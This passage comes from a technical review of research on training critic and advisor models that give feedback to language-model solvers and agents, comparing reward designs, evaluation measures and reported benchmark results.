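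The paper also gives two different values for β₁, the weight of the verdict term. It is 0.2 in the main text but 0.9 in an appendix. The appendix reports tests of only 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, which gave accuracies on GSM8K of 74.60%, 75.89% and 74.68%. The main results also report 75.89%, which suggests that the experiments used 0.9. These tests don't show how well 0.2 would work.

Xi and colleagues also had GPT-4o examine 600 critiques that had led the solver to fix a wrong answer. Given the reference solutions, GPT-4o judged 96.2% of the verdicts correct and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. About 40 of the 600 would therefore have earned the full revision reward without being rated high quality, even though the critic's training had included a verdict reward. Because the sample contained only successes, it can't show how often good critiques fail.

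Tang and colleagues had already used a similar order of training, with a stricter reward. Their critic receives 1 for a correct verdict. It receives an extra reward, equal to the share of eight revisions that are correct, only if the first answer was wrong and the critic flagged it. The critic therefore gets nothing extra when the solver fixes a wrong answer that the critic had called correct. Averaging over eight revisions also reduces the noise from the solver.

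Their comparison better supports the order of training. After 600 steps on verdicts alone, 300 steps with both rewards brought the solver to 21.2% on AIME25. Another round of verdict training instead brought it to 19.6%, and using both rewards from the start gave 19.5%. Training on verdicts first and then on both rewards also worked best on AIME24 and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems.

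Meng and colleagues found the same ranking for web pages, but their results are weaker evidence about critiques. They trained one model to write, critique and revise pages. Its revised pages scored 41.5 on their WebRise benchmark with staged rewards and 39.5 with both rewards from the start. Most of that lead was already present in the first drafts, which scored 39.1 and 37.3. Revision added 2.4 points with staging and 2.2 without it. With the revision-based reward alone, revision added 3.7 points, though those first drafts were weaker and left more to fix.

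Their verdict reward corrects a flaw in plain verdict accuracy, which can give a high score to a critic that approves everything. For example, a critic that called every GSM8K answer correct would score 75.66% with Xi and colleagues' 7B solver, because the solver gets that share of the problems right. The verdict reward instead adds the critic's accuracy on a page's failed requirements to its accuracy on the satisfied ones and subtracts 1, so a critic that approves everything gets 0 on a page with both kinds.

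### Two later reward designs

Two methods from 2026, ReCrit and ProCrit, use more elaborate rewards. The table compares how each reward treats the four possible changes. For ProCrit, it shows only the part of the reward that depends on the revision.

| Reward | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Right to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
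| Correction | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ReCrit | 1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| *ProCrit* | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train the model that revises rather than a critic. The feedback comes from templates that challenge the answer, request a check or express agreement, but contain no information about the solution. The model has to learn when to keep its answer.

The choice of numbers matters because each GRPO group contains different first answers to the same question. Suppose a group of four contains one example of each change. The revision reward gives both right revisions an advantage of +1 and both wrong ones −1. ReCrit's reward gives +1.15 for the repair, +0.63 for the preserved answer, −0.30 for the persistent error and −1.48 for the spoiled answer. If a developer instead compared several critiques of one first answer, GRPO would cancel the differences between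 the four numbers.

Across three science benchmarks, ReCrit raised Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy after feedback from 45.40% to 55.59%. Rewarding only the final answer had almost no net effect, because the model fixed 3.89% of answers and broke 3.72%. With the four-case reward and its tuned weights, it fixed 7.27% and broke 2.17%.

The headline figure also depends on a separate model that reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses one. Without this model, accuracy was 53.00% and the broken share was 1.68%. Adding it raised the broken share to 4.58%, above the untrained model's 2.68%. Some of the gain may therefore come from this extra model answering the questions again.

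ReCrit's reward depends only on whether answers are correct, so it does not reward sound reasons for changing or keeping an answer. The reward is also larger for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right answers, which could encourage poor first answers. Xu and colleagues limit this risk by focusing training on the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell from 39.2% to 37.9% for the 4B model but rose from 45.3% to 46.6% for the 9B model, so there is no consistent sign of the problem.

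*ProCrit* trains a critic for sarcasm detection and adds a reward for the critic's quality score. The score s can be 0, 1 or 2, and the critic earns s − 1 if the solver's draft has the right label and 1 − s if it has the wrong one. This calibrates the score only roughly. If a share p of similar drafts are right, the expected reward is (2p − 1)(s − 1), so an extreme score is always best unless p is exactly one half. The critic's instructions reserve a score of 1 for partly sound reasoning, but the reward never favors that score. Under the same instructions, a right label doesn't guarantee a high score, yet the critic gets a reward of −1 if it gives 0 to bad reasoning that reached the right label.

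With the solver held fixed, training the critic with reinforcement learning raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 81.5 to 83.1 on one benchmark. F1 fell to 82.2 without the score reward, 82.4 without the reward for correct formatting, and 82.6 without the revision-based reward. These small differences don't establish which reward matters most.

In *ProCrit*, the solver revises every draft and sees only the critic's written feedback, so an accurate score can't stop it from making a correct draft wrong. On a benchmark of Reddit posts, revision lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 85.7%.

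The revision-based part has the same values as the difference reward, and it doesn't require a useful explanation. Sarcasm detection has only two labels, so a solver can fix any wrong draft by switching to the other label. A critique that only says the label is wrong could therefore earn as much reward as one that explains the joke.

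## How should the quality of a critic be measured?

Researchers measure a critic's quality in three ways. They compare its verdicts with an answer key, have people or models rate the text of its critiques, or count how many answers a solver gets right after reading the critiques. These measures can disagree, as they do in CTRL.

### Better verdicts without better results

Xie and colleagues scored CTRL's verdicts on CodeContests with F1, calculated separately for right and wrong programs and then averaged. The averaging matters because only about 8% of the solver's programs are right. A critic that called every program wrong would score 95.9 on the wrong programs and 0 on the right ones, for an average of 48.

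| Critic | Verdict F1 | Problems solved after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.19 | 8.36% |
| Fine-tuned only | 68.55 | 8.36% |
| CTRL | 69.10 | 11.76% |

Fine-tuning raised the verdict score by more than 7 points, but the solver solved no more problems. Reinforcement learning then raised the verdict score by only 0.55 points but raised the solver's success rate by 3.4 points. A developer who judged the two stages by verdicts alone would have kept fine-tuning and dropped reinforcement learning, even though only reinforcement learning helped the solver.

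Reinforcement learning also moved the two F1 scores behind the average in opposite directions, lowering the score for one kind of program from 95.54 to 93.19 and raising it for the other from 41.26 to 45.02. Xie and colleagues label the higher scores as those for passing programs, but the labels appear to be swapped. So few programs pass that a critic that recognized them this well would also have to score very high on the failing ones. If the labels are swapped, reinforcement learning made the critic better at recognizing correct programs, which fits the drop in the broken share from 3.03% to 0.85%.

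Human ratings also show that a right verdict doesn't guarantee a good critique. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques from CriticBench, an older test that scores critics by their verdicts. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but the raters considered almost a third of these low in quality (26.0% of all critiques). Another 14.6% of all critiques were high in quality despite a wrong verdict. Critiques with wrong verdicts were rated high in quality more often (78%) than those with right ones (68%). This difference may be due to chance or to how the raters understood quality, but it doesn't support using verdicts to measure quality.

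### Good critiques that the solver can't use

Rating the feedback text directly has a different weakness, which is that higher-rated feedback may not improve the revisions much. Kim and colleagues replaced a small critic with a larger one on 1,000 writing prompts, keeping the solver and its drafts the same. For all five solvers, a judge model that did not see the revisions rated the larger critic's feedback 0.10 to 0.33 points higher on a 10-point scale. But the revisions improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points. Two of the solvers followed the larger critic's feedback less closely, and the other three followed it about as closely as before. A larger solver given the same critiques improved the revisions by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

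In one example, the solver revised a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the plot. An 8-billion-parameter critic suggested separate changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the solver made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the dialogue. The judge rated the larger critic's feedback higher (9.00 vs. 8.33), but the solver adopted only fragments of it and scored lower for following it (3.50 vs. 8.75). Kim and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

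An older benchmark, *CriticEval* (2024), partly supports the use of ratings. The solver InternLM2-20B revised its answers using feedback from three sources. Feedback rated 2.24, 7.53 and 8.00 led to correction scores of 7.15, 10.33 and 50.50, respectively, on tasks with objective answers. The ratings put the sources in the right order but did not reflect how much their effects differed. The best feedback, written by people, was rated only slightly higher than the second-best but led to a correction score almost five times as high. Ratings can identify very poor feedback, but they are a poor guide to how much a solver will improve when the critiques are decent.

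### A two-state model of repeated revision

Counting corrections avoids both problems, but the result after one round can be misleading about later rounds. Let k be the probability that a right answer stays right after feedback, and r the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If a share aₜ of the answers is right after t rounds, the share after the next round is

aₜ₊₁ = k aₜ + r (1 − aₜ)

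Xie and colleagues used this model to compare two hypothetical critics for a solver that starts with 10% of its answers right. The strong critic preserves 90% of right answers and fixes 30% of wrong ones, so the share of right answers after one round is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 36%. The weak critic preserves 70% and fixes 15%, which gives 20.5%.

Accuracy stops changing when the solver spoils as many answers as it fixes, that is, when (1 − k)a = r(1 − a). Solving for a gives the limit:

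a* = r / (1 − k + r)

The limit is 75% with the strong critic and 33% with the weak one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the path to this limit:

aₜ = a* − (k − r)ᵗ (a* − a₀)

After five rounds, the strong critic would bring the solver to 70% and the weak one to 32%. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy a₀, so a solver that started at 50% would get worse with the weak critic, falling to 42.5% after one round and eventually to 33%. The limit is also the break-even point from the first section.

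The model shows why the broken share matters more than a single round suggests. The table applies the model to the first-round results on CodeContests.

| Critic | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Predicted limit | Actual result after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5% | 23.1% | 9.8% | 9.21% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.48% |
| CTRL | 5.1% | 10.8% | 32.2% | 16.24% |

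GPT-4o and CTRL were only about one point apart after the first round because there were few correct programs for their critiques to break. As more programs become correct, the rate at which critiques break them matters more, so CTRL's predicted limit is almost twice GPT-4o's. But these limits are rough. CTRL's critiques broke 7 of 65 correct programs, and if they had broken 10, its limit would be 25%.

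The model also assumes that k and r stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues used one round of revision to predict the results of five rounds, for eight models on eight datasets, and reported a close fit. However, their models answered the same question again without a separate critic.

CTRL's gains shrank faster than the model predicts, presumably because the solver fixed the easy programs first. Suppose a solver has a 60% chance of fixing each answer in one half of its wrong answers and no chance of fixing those in the other half. On average, it fixes 30% of its wrong answers in the first round but only 17% of the remaining ones in the second, because many of the fixable answers are already right.

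### What an oracle hides

In many experiments, revision stops as soon as an answer key or a test accepts the answer. The checker then acts as an oracle that reveals whether each answer is right. Because right answers are never revised, k = 1 and the limit becomes r / r, or 100%, for any critic with a repair rate above zero. With an oracle, the weak critic from the example would bring the solver to 60% after five rounds instead of 32%.

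Because the oracle keeps right answers from reaching the critic, the evaluation can't measure how often the critic would find fault with a right answer, or how often its feedback would lead the solver to change a right answer to a wrong one. Using the oracle also rewards repeated guessing. A solver with an independent 10% chance of being right on each attempt would find the right answer within six attempts 47% of the time, without any feedback.

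Using an oracle is reasonable if the deployed system will also have one, as when a programmer has a complete set of tests. The fair comparison is then with repeated attempts that use the same oracle.

### Would the solver have improved anyway?

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues made this comparison in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), using each of thirteen open-weight models as both solver and critic. The solver had up to ten attempts, and a checker ended the loop at the first correct answer. The table shows the rise in accuracy from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points.

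| Test | Retry without feedback | Solver's own feedback | Best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Solvers that retried without feedback gained 43% to 56% as much as they did with the best critic. The last column also somewhat overstates the benefit of critics, because it reports the best critic for each solver, not one chosen in advance.

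The choice of solver explained 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gains, and the choice of critic only 1.3% to 12.4%. These shares depend on the models compared, which here ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. The critic could still make a substantial difference for a given solver, but a critic's score means little unless we know which solver used its feedback. Cupiał and colleagues also found that a model's skill at the task doesn't reliably predict its skill as a critic. In 28.9% to 41.4% of the comparable pairs, the model that solved fewer problems was the better critic.

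A control can also show that feedback matters. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compared second attempts with and without a critic, using equal computation, on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Late in training, the critic's feedback raised an agent's reward by 7.54, while new attempts without a critic raised it by 0.23.

In other cases, feedback adds almost nothing unless the critic can see the grading criteria. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks that require specialist knowledge and are graded against a list of criteria. Independent retries met 36.5% of the criteria that the first attempt had failed. Attempts that used critiques met 36.8% when the critic could not see the criteria and 73.8% when it could. *RefineBench* (2025), which scores revisions with checklists, also found small gains when models revised unaided and much larger ones when they received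 feedback on what to fix. A benchmark that shows the critic the grading criteria therefore measures how well the critic passes on information that it may not have in ordinary use.

The solver can also fail to act on good feedback. In one of Yen and colleagues' examples, an assistant for side-hustle advice had to decline off-topic questions, but GPT-5.2 answered one about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback pointed out that it should have declined. In each revision, GPT-5.2 kept its answer and only changed which painting business it recommended, so it failed all five attempts. Given the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added a refusal and passed on its fourth attempt.

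Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check how much of the feedback each of 842 revisions addressed. It judged that 22% addressed none of it, 34% some and 44% all. Many revisions in the last group still failed, because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. A score based only on the final result counts all of these failures against the critic.

### TAISCORE

Kim and colleagues developed TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), the stricter reward for writing tasks described earlier, to separate the critic's contribution from what the solver does by itself. The judge gives four scores from 1 to 10, which cover the quality of the critique, how closely the solver followed it, how much the targeted aspect improved, and faithfulness to the prompt.

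The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which serves as the critic's reward. The judge writes the four other scores first so that it can take them into account, but no formula combines them. The judge is instructed to give a low final score if the critique is vague or if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

Kim and colleagues used the WritingBench benchmark for their comparison, described earlier, of different feedback on the same drafts. The table adds three more kinds of feedback: generic advice, critiques from a larger untrained critic, and critiques from a critic trained only on critique quality. Scores are out of 100.

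| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same generic advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| TAISCORE critic's critique of another draft | +0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 |
| Critic trained on critique quality alone | +1.90 |
| Critic trained on outcome gain alone | +2.11 |
| TAISCORE critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

The critiques of other drafts are the most informative control. They came from the same critic and had the same style, but the solver improved less with them than with no critique, presumably because they led it to try to fix problems that its draft did not have. The matching critiques beat the best control by 1.77 points, so almost two-thirds of the gain depended on feedback specific to the draft.

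Kim and colleagues trained one critic only on the quality of its critiques, as rated by a judge that never saw a revision. It still achieved 90% of the gain of the critic trained on outcomes. Yu and colleagues had found that training on a judge's direct ratings of critiques could make a critic worse. Kim and colleagues' ratings may have been more useful because their judge scored six specific qualities, including whether the advice was actionable and focused on the most important problems.

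It is less clear why TAISCORE outperforms the outcome reward. Kim and colleagues argue that an outcome reward can credit a critique for an improvement it did not cause. But GRPO compares critiques of the same draft, so improvements the solver would have made anyway cancel out on average.

The outcome reward was also much coarser than TAISCORE. It had three values, for a revision that was better than the draft, about equal or worse, while TAISCORE has ten. If 80% of revisions are better than the draft, all four critiques in a group will get the top outcome reward 41% of the time, and the critic will learn nothing from that group. A ten-point outcome score would be a fairer comparison and might close part of the 0.67-point gap.

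### Benchmarks that score corrections

RealCritic contains 2,093 problems, each with a solution, and half of the solutions are correct. A model critiques each solution and writes a corrected version, and its score is the share of corrected versions that are right. Six models scored between 55.1% and 65.6%, while leaving every solution unchanged would score about 50%.

The 50% baseline is too easy to beat, however, because the same model writes the critique and the correction, so a good problem-solver can do well by ignoring the given solution. *RealCritic* adjusted its instructions and added a check to discourage this shortcut. Even so, three of the six models did clearly better when they solved the same problems from scratch. GPT-4o, for example, got 58.6% right from scratch but 55.1% after critiquing a given solution. OpenAI's o1-mini got 59.3% right from scratch and 65.6% after critiquing,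 which is better evidence that critiquing helped.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) avoids this problem by having a separate model make the correction. A review tool comments on a proposed code change, and a coding agent revises the code using the comments. The revision then has to pass tests based on human reviewers' original criticisms. The evaluated tools together solved only about 40% of the tasks.

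A useful review can pass under this method even if it is worded differently from the human one. In one case, a human reviewer's comment and one from OpenAI's Codex both said that a function for checking keyboard layouts could crash on the input [1]. The two comments had a similarity of 0 on a common measure of overlapping word sequences. But the coding agent fixed the bug using Codex's comment, so the review passed.

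But a test can also be too narrow. In another case, the reviewed code limited text entries to 200 characters. The human reviewer recommended a field type without that limit, while Claude Code suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it. A model judge decided that the two reviews raised the same concern, but Claude Code's review failed the test. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the human's suggestion solved the underlying problem. However, the test checked whether the code contained the name of the recommended field type, so it could also have failed a review that removed the limit another way. A tool also gets no credit for finding a real bug that the human reviewer missed.

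Correction tests may also fail to penalize false alarms. A review with one correct comment and twenty mistaken ones can still lead to code that passes. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) therefore measures both how often a tool finds the defect and what share of its comments is actionable, using 584 code changes with known defects. The best systems found about a third of the defects. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), which covers tasks with images, reports separate scores for verdicts, critique texts and corrections, so that readers can see a low score on one even when the others are high.

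### Who judges the judge?

Both benchmarks use language models as judges. CR-Bench-v2 uses three, and MM-CRITIC uses GPT-4.1, guided by reference critiques. When a task has no answer key, a model usually has to judge whether a revision is better, even if the benchmark scores only corrections.

This becomes circular if the same model supplies the training data and the grades. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to score, explain and revise answers using examples written by GPT-5. It compared the trained models' explanations with GPT-5's and had GPT-5 judge the revisions, of which GPT-5 rated 73.17% as improved and 6.72% as worse. The best trained model's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the reference scores, compared with 0.921 for GPT-5. But the references were GPT-5's own scores, kept only where two other models agreed, so the higher correlation shows that the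 trained model reproduces this set of labels well, but not that it judges answers better than GPT-5.

Kim and colleagues checked their judge, gpt-oss-120B, by having Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, score the same 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges shared a top choice for 89.5% of the prompts, counting ties, and agreed on which revision was better in 77.9% of the pairs that neither scored as a tie. This agreement makes it less likely that the reward reflects one model's peculiarities, but both models could share a bias, such as scoring longer texts higher.

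Three people also compared solvers' answers to 50 writing prompts, after the solvers had trained on the revisions. On 35 prompts, a majority preferred the solver trained with the TAISCORE critic to the one trained with the 120-billion-parameter critic, and on 7 a majority preferred the latter. The human study did not include the critics trained on outcome gain or critique quality alone, so the evidence that TAISCORE is better than these simpler rewards comes entirely from model judges.

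## How are advisors trained for agents that act over many steps?

In the methods described so far, the solver revises its answer once after each critique, and a test or a judge scores the revision immediately. An agent instead takes an action, such as running a search or opening a file, reads the result and chooses its next action. It may do this dozens of times before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Researchers often call a critic for an agent an advisor, because it may comment on half-finished work or give guidance before the agent has done anything.

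### Why credit is harder to assign

The effect of good advice is harder to detect in long episodes. Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right. It has a 95% chance on each of 19 steps but only a 50% chance on the other one, which good advice raises to 95%. Scoring that step alone would show a difference of 45 percentage points. But the agent is scored only at the end, and it gets the other 19 steps all right only 38% of the time. It therefore succeeds in 36% of episodes with the advice and 19% without it. Detecting this smaller difference with the same confidence takes about nine times as many episodes as scoring the step alone would.

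An advisor may also speak several times in one episode. *VICT* (2026), a paper on training agents, notes that training often gives every action in an episode the same advantage. If an advisor speaks six times and only its fourth remark saves the episode, this kind of training makes all six remarks more likely. The errors cancel out over many episodes, but slowly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to divide credit among steps, reports that researchers have tested these methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns. It also reports that current methods ignore the value of messages between agents, which would include an advisor's remarks.

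### Reflections on a failed attempt

An early method avoided the problem of shared credit by giving advice only between attempts. In *Retroformer*, Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 or GPT-4 as a frozen agent. After a failed attempt, a 7-billion-parameter model read the record and wrote a short reflection with a likely cause and a new plan. The agent then started the task again with the reflection in its prompt. If Gᵢ is the total reward of attempt i, the reflection earned

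Gᵢ₊₁ − Gᵢ

Yao and colleagues set the agent's sampling temperature to zero so that it always chose the most likely token, and differences between attempts came mostly from the reflections.

Retroformer collected its training data in advance. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, it gathered 3,383 reflections, of which 1,084 led to a better next attempt. It sampled two reflections on each failure, ran a new attempt with each, and marked the reflection that led to the better result as preferred. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, and PPO then trained the reflection model on the predicted scores.

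The table shows success rates with GPT-3 as the agent. In Reflexion, an earlier method with the same loop, an untrained model writes the reflections. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a coffee machine.

| Method | HotPotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflections | 34% | 62.69% | 33% |
| Reflexion, four retries | 50% | 84.33% | 35% |
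| Retroformer, four retries | 54% | 100% | 36% |

Only the ALFWorld result shows a clear benefit from training. Retroformer beat Reflexion by just four of 100 test tasks on HotPotQA and one of 100 on WebShop. Retroformer also sampled several reflections at test time and kept the one its reward model scored highest, so some of the gain may come from selection rather than training.

A reflection could also help without being accurate. In one example, the agent had to name the Teen Titans spinoff series that a certain actress had worked on. It found the actress but answered with both "Teen Titans" and "Teen Titans Go!", when only the second is a spinoff. The untrained model's reflection repeated the failed steps. The trained model's reflection pointed to the word "spinoff", which Yao and colleagues count as a better diagnosis. But it also wrongly said that the agent had found only a video game.

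The method needs an oracle to identify failed attempts, because the reflection model's prompt includes the fact that the attempt failed. The agent also has to be able to start again, and starting again doesn't help if it has already done something irreversible, such as sending the wrong email.

### Advice written for each task

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains small open-weight models to advise solvers that developers can use only through a paid service. In the simplest version of the method, called Advisor Models, the advisor reads the task and writes advice before the solver starts. In another, as in CTRL, the solver makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it and the solver revises. For software agents, the advisor gives advice at the start and after every five actions. In each case, GRPO trains the advisor on the score of the solver's final result.

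The table shows the results with the solvers used in training, which were GPT-4.1 mini for taxes, GPT-4o mini for translation and Gemini 2.5 Flash for software. The translation score measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material.

| Measure | Solver alone | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
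| Translation score | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software issues solved | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Steps per software issue | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

The tax test had only 25 cases, so the gain over the solver alone is three cases on average. The translation gain is more convincing because the solver's score with the trained advisor is closer to the human score of 51.6 than to its score without one.

Only the software test involved an agent acting over many steps, and there the advisor saved steps without solving more issues. This fits the reward, which was 0 for an unsolved issue and otherwise

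0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40

A solution in 14 steps earns 0.825 and one in 19 steps earns 0.7625, so saving five steps adds about 0.06, while failing loses the entire reward. The untrained advisor, which was instructed to encourage efficiency, made the agent faster but less successful. Training restored the success rate and kept most of the speed. Asawa and colleagues had removed issues from the training set if the agent never solved them in five unaided tries, so the advisor had little chance to learn how to help with them.

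After training, the advisor's advice was shorter and more immediate. For a bug in a property called "statistics", the untrained advisor wrote a four-part plan with sample code. The trained advisor told the agent to look at how the property was implemented and gave a command to search for it.

An advisor can also learn facts that the solver has no access to. In one experiment, each user wanted reviews of a particular length, which no prompt stated. The advisor learned from scores alone that a user named Matei wanted reviews of about 10 words, and the solver's average reward reached 0.94 out of 1. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, training brought no significant gain. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to the advisor having nothing to learn there that the solver didn't already know.

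Training the solver still works better than training an advisor when developers can do it. In a test with open-weight models, training the solver raised its translation score from 31.17 to 42.38, while training a smaller advisor raised the score to 38.98, about 70% of the gain from training the solver.

### Finding the advice that should change

*Advisor Models* gives all the advice in an episode the same reward. This may matter little if the advisor gives advice three times in 14 steps, but *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains an advisor that can give advice, or none, before each of the agent's responses.

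They give the example of an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. After a failed booking, a review of the episode might suggest looking up the identifier and giving more detailed advice about the search. Both suggestions are valid, but only the first would change the result. Training the advisor on the second could even do harm, because the same parameters produce its advice in other situations.

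AdviSD keeps the GRPO reward and adds corrections. After an imperfect episode, another model reviews the episode and flags up to five of the advisor's decisions. A copy of the advisor then receives this feedback, and the original advisor learns to match the copy's word choices without receiving the feedback.

To decide which corrections to learn from, the advisor calculates how probable the agent's recorded response was with its advice in the prompt and without it. If y is the response, with T tokens, the score is

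c = (log-probability of y with the advice − log-probability of y without it) / T

AdviSD ignores a correction if the size of c is below a threshold, because the original advice then made little difference to the predicted response. It does not apply this test to flagged silences, since they contain no advice to remove. The score requires no new episodes, but it is only a proxy, because the probabilities come from the advisor, not the agent.

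On BFCL-v3, a test of tool use over several turns, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 57.8% without an advisor and 61.4% with one trained on the final reward alone. It scored 62.7% when the advisor learned from every correction, 62.9% when the advisor learned from a random subset, and 67.8% when the advisor learned from the selected corrections. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, learning from the selected corrections raised accuracy from 58.9% to 63.1%.

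The advisor evidently still had much to learn after training with the shared reward. But AdviSD's extra gain depends on another model's reading of tool results and task checks, so it doesn't show how much could be gained by using the final reward alone more effectively.

### Branching in the middle of an attempt

Caddie, the critic that Polezhaev and colleagues trained for agents, uses only the final reward but makes a more precise comparison. Training works as follows:

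1. The frozen agent, Qwen3-4B, works on a task until a randomly chosen step from 1 to 10 (from 2 to 10 on ALFWorld). If the episode ends before that step, the critic writes nothing.
2. The critic, which starts as a copy of the same model, reads the record so far and writes 16 critiques.
3. The agent continues from the same point 16 times, once with each critique, until the episode ends.
4. A critique earns 1 if its continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. A malformed critique earns −1, and the agent doesn't run a continuation for it.
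5. The algorithm compares the 16 rewards and updates the critic. It uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with equal rewards and samples new ones to replace them.

All 16 episodes have the same beginning, so a lucky or unlucky start can't favor one critique over another. Each continuation also contains only one new critique, so the reward doesn't have to be divided between it and later advice. *VICT* lists earlier methods that train agents by branching this way, and Caddie applies the idea to advice. Branching doesn't remove the randomness of the steps after the critique, so the loss of signal in the 20-step example remains.

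The table shows success rates with the agent used in training. The prompted critics received instructions but no training as critics. Kimi K3 is a much larger model from Moonshot AI.

| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56% | 10.38% | 23.79% |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 23.25% | 16.06% | 20.24% |
| Prompted Kimi K3 | 29.13% | 19.19% | 30.22% |
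| Caddie | 46.88% | 21.13% | 49.72% |

The comparison with prompted Qwen3-4B isolates the effect of training, because Caddie started from the same model. Training added 23.6 points with supplied passages, 29.5 on ALFWorld and 5.1 with Wikipedia search. A likely reason for the smaller gain with search is that advice can't help much if the search doesn't return the right article. Caddie's lead over Kimi K3 in the Wikipedia test was 1.9 points, but each average had a standard error of more than 2 points, so the two critics may be equally good there.

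In ALFWorld, the critic also had to generalize somewhat beyond its training. Polezhaev and colleagues trained it on three types of household task, with 12 actions per episode and one critique, and tested it on six types, with 50 actions and up to three critiques.

As with Advisor Models, training the solver directly worked slightly better. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, the directly trained solver from the first section scored about 3 points higher than the untrained solver with Caddie.

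### When should the agent get advice?

During training, Polezhaev and colleagues choose at random when the critic intervenes. In the main tests, the agent can call the critic as a tool to ask for advice, up to three times per episode. A fixed schedule is simpler, but small changes in timing can have large effects. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success on MuSiQue with supplied passages when a critique arrives at one fixed step. It compares two critics that differ in how many continuations were used to determine each critique's reward during training.

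| Critic's training | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuation | 22.12% | 17.75% | 30.88% | 33.69% |
| Five continuations | 23.06% | 13.81% | 27.88% | 32.56% |

Moving the critique from step 3 to step 4 raised success by 13 points with one critic and 14 with the other, so the dip at step 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. With a critique at step 3, the agent did worse than it had in the main tests without a critic. Polezhaev and colleagues can explain only some of the timing effects. In an airline customer-service task, for example, a critique at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent might already have committed to it.

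Letting the agent decide when to ask for a critique avoids choosing a step for each task, but it doesn't guarantee good timing. In selected comparisons with at most one critique, a fixed step did better than the agent's own choice. With Qwen3-4B, the rates were 28.00% and 26.88%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider with a larger solver, at 25.94% against 19.06%. Polezhaev and colleagues chose these examples to show that a fixed step can win, so the examples favor it. A developer would also have to find the right step in advance.

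Agents may also never ask for advice. When Asawa and colleagues offered their advisor as a tool, solvers rarely called it. Polezhaev and colleagues saw their critic used more often, but they had prompted the agent to ask. In the ALFWorld prompt, they described reviews as part of the normal workflow and told the agent to use at least one, so their results don't show that an agent will recognize on its own when it needs help.

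Other research also suggests that agents are poor at judging when to ask for help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studied when agents ask users to clarify incomplete instructions. In 300 sessions, none of the frontier models asked when an answer would have helped most. Some asked too often and others never asked. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) instead treats the decision to consult a stronger model as a skill to learn.

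An interruption can also derail an attempt that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compared generic warnings with explanations tailored to the agent's situation. The explanations slightly helped Qwen3-8B but made MiniMax-M2.1 substantially worse, so predicting that an agent will fail is not enough to justify interrupting it.

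### Other rewards and the cost of branching

Polezhaev and colleagues also tried three changes to the reward. The first was to average five continuations per critique instead of using one. Late in training, this made the results fluctuate less, but final performance was similar. They kept using one because averaging required five times as many continuations. Asawa and colleagues had considered the same kind of averaging and found that it took too much compute.

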